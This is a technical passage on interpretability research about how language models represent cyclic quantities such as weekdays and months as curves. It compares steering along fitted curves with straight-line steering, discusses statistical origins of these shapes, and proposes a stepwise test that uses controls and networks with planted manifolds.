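If the days of the week lie on a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint along the circle is between Tuesday and Wednesday, at a distance of 1 from the centre.

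The researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the output each time. Steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order. Steering in a straight line often made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes gave unrelated tokens more probability than any single day.

The table compares the two methods on four tasks. The correlations are between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The departure measures how far the steered outputs were from the fitted curve of normal outputs, so lower is better.

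| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line | Departure along the curve | Departure in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Following the curve reduced the departure by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The published formula defines the departure as an average over the path, but an average of 5.21 would mean almost no overlap with normal outputs. The figures may instead be totals over the points on the path, so only comparisons within each row are reliable.

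Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, using the first 32 of their 64 dimensions. These paths followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines. The search aimed only to match the outputs, so its agreement with the activation curve supports a connection between the two curves.

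They argue that fitting the curve to natural activations helps avoid the empty alignments that Sutter and colleagues described. This is a constraint, since the forward test never adjusts the curve to make steering succeed. But the researchers still have some freedom because they supply the order of the values.

#### Surfaces and images

In the first of two further experiments on quantities with a known geometry, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface shifted the model's predictions in that direction and left the other coordinate nearly unchanged. Distances along the activation surface and distances along the output surface had a correlation of 0.99.

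The second experiment used a small network trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The correlation was again 0.99 along the curve, but 0.06 along a straight line. The 0.99 is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position, so both curves came from the same activations. The predicted images are more convincing. The car moved smoothly when the researchers followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped when they followed the straight line.

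#### What steering cannot exclude

The average activation for Tuesday comes from questions whose answer is Tuesday. A path through the averages in calendar order will therefore tend to produce the days in calendar order, even if the model does not represent the days on a continuous curve. A useful control would be a smooth curve through the same averages in a shuffled order. If the model interpolates between neighbouring days, the shuffled curve should give unnatural outputs between the averages.

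A single straight line is also a weak baseline. A fairer one is a path of short straight segments between neighbouring days, which a dictionary with one direction for each day can produce. On a flat circle, the midpoint of each segment is still 90% as far from the centre as the days are, so the path's outputs could be almost as natural.

The choice of layer also limits what steering can show. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and Feucht and colleagues located its addition in layer 18. Steering at layer 28 can show how the model turns an answer into probabilities, but not that it used the curve to calculate the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they steered were the same outputs they measured, not intermediate quantities. A concept such as sycophancy would be harder to test because no list of tokens displays its possible values.

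Finally, an intervention can create an effect that doesn't occur naturally. Sutter and colleagues mention this general risk, which they call "interpretability illusions". Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Monday and −1 for Tuesday, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from Monday to Tuesday changes Tuesday's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes only because the intervention has given the second coordinate a value that it never has on real inputs. Measuring how much each coordinate varies on ordinary text would reveal this.

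### Shapes from word statistics

Some curves may reflect the statistics of the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur near each other, relative to how common each month is, depends mainly on the interval between them, a property they call translation symmetry. For example, January and March occur together about as often, by this measure, as June and August.

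They connected this pattern to word embeddings, which learn from how often words occur together. Such a model approximately stores the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix. If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. The first pair gives a circle, and higher frequencies add ripples.

If co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, the theory also predicts the size of the ripples. The variance at frequency n is approximately proportional to

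1 / (1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls, and the whole year has length 2. With σ = 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the second frequency has 32% as much variance as the first, and the third has 15%. For years of history, which don't wrap around, the theory gives the same kinds of waves as a horseshoe. The bend that makes PCA plots hard to interpret is therefore also what the theory predicts for the representations themselves.

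The predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The shape also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, provided the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year, such as "snow" and "harvest", which can still show which months are close.

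This work makes it more likely that the circles and ripples are real properties of the representations. It also makes a shape weaker evidence that the model uses it, because the same shapes appear in word embeddings, which are not used to add months. GPT-2 is consistent with this explanation, since it has a circle of weekdays but cannot reliably do weekday arithmetic.

Later layers can still use a shape that has a statistical origin. A model could learn a circle from word frequencies and then learn to calculate with it. To show this, researchers need evidence about the later layers, such as weights that shift every value by the same amount.

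The grid experiment helps separate the two questions because the training text can't have contained that arrangement of arbitrary words. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the activation geometry constrains the outputs wherever the geometry comes from. The experiment rules out the statistics of the training text as the direct source of the geometry, but the geometry could still come from the statistics of the prompt, since neighbours on the grid appear next to each other in the random walk.

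### A worked test for days of the week

To see how the checks work together, suppose the weights of a bilinear layer suggest that the days of the week lie on a circle in a particular plane.

#### Predicting the order

The researchers first write down the order they expect, since a single quadratic form doesn't identify positions along its level set and so can't supply the order. They also have to specify the frequency. The days appear in calendar order if consecutive days are 51° apart, and in two other regular orders if they are 103° or 154° apart. Accepting any of the three would raise the chance of a lucky match from 1 in 360 to 1 in 120.

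Next, they run the model on many sentences that mention each day and project each day's average activations onto the plane. Finding the days in the correct order would be some evidence for the plane, but a random plane might also show that order, because projecting a circle onto almost any plane gives an ellipse with the points in the same order. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random plane would shrink the circle to about 4% of its size but preserve the order, unless other differences between the days obscured it. The proposed plane should therefore also contain much more of the variation between days than random planes do.

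#### Unseen phrases

The researchers then predict positions on the circle for abbreviations, translations, and phrases that don't name the day they refer to, such as "two days before Sunday". Phrases for times between the named days, such as "very early on Monday", can test whether the circle is continuous.

Suppose researchers choose 20 phrases and count a prediction as correct if it is within 26° of the right position. Each target then covers about a seventh of the circle, so chance would give about three correct predictions. If the phrases are independent, ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 6,000 attempts. Failing this test would suggest that the plane separates seven words without representing time.

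#### Moving along and across the curve

To test whether the model uses the circle, the researchers ask it "What day is two days from Monday?" and rotate the activation by 51° within the plane. If it does, the answer should change from Wednesday to Thursday, and rotating by half as much should split most of the probability between those two days.

If the angle represents the day, moving a small distance across the curve, towards or away from the centre, should leave the preferred answer unchanged, though it may affect the model's confidence. At the centre, the model should have little basis for choosing any day. If changing the radius switches the answer from Monday to Thursday, the proposed description is wrong.

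#### Comparing with other subspaces

As a control, the researchers repeat the rotations in other planes of the same layer. Randomly oriented planes are a weak control because they contain very little of the activation. A fairer control has the same number of dimensions and about the same variance on ordinary text as the tested plane, and the interventions in both should move the activation equally far.

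They also train several SAEs with different starting weights and use their weekday entries to make the same changes. Both methods may work on the named days. To distinguish the methods, the researchers can adapt the earlier held-out test for character counts by excluding every mention of Wednesday when they train the SAEs and fit the days' positions. Only the circle then predicts where Wednesday should be. If the SAEs work equally well on Wednesday and on times between the days, the test gives no reason to prefer the circle.

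#### A network with a planted manifold

The last step is to run the whole procedure on small networks whose contents the researchers control. In some, they place the weekdays on a circle and train a bilinear layer to add days. In others, they build two unrelated AND circuits, which can give exactly the same interaction matrix. The people analysing the networks shouldn't know which are which.

Testing a detection procedure on networks with and without planted circles measures its error rates, which a single plot cannot do. Suppose the procedure detects 90% of the planted circles but also reports circles in 20% of the networks without them. If the same rates hold in a language model, and only one in 20 of the planes suggested by its weights contains a real circle, about 19% of the reported circles will be real. The planted networks should also include noise and superposition, because a procedure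 that works only on clean examples may have a much higher error rate in a language model.
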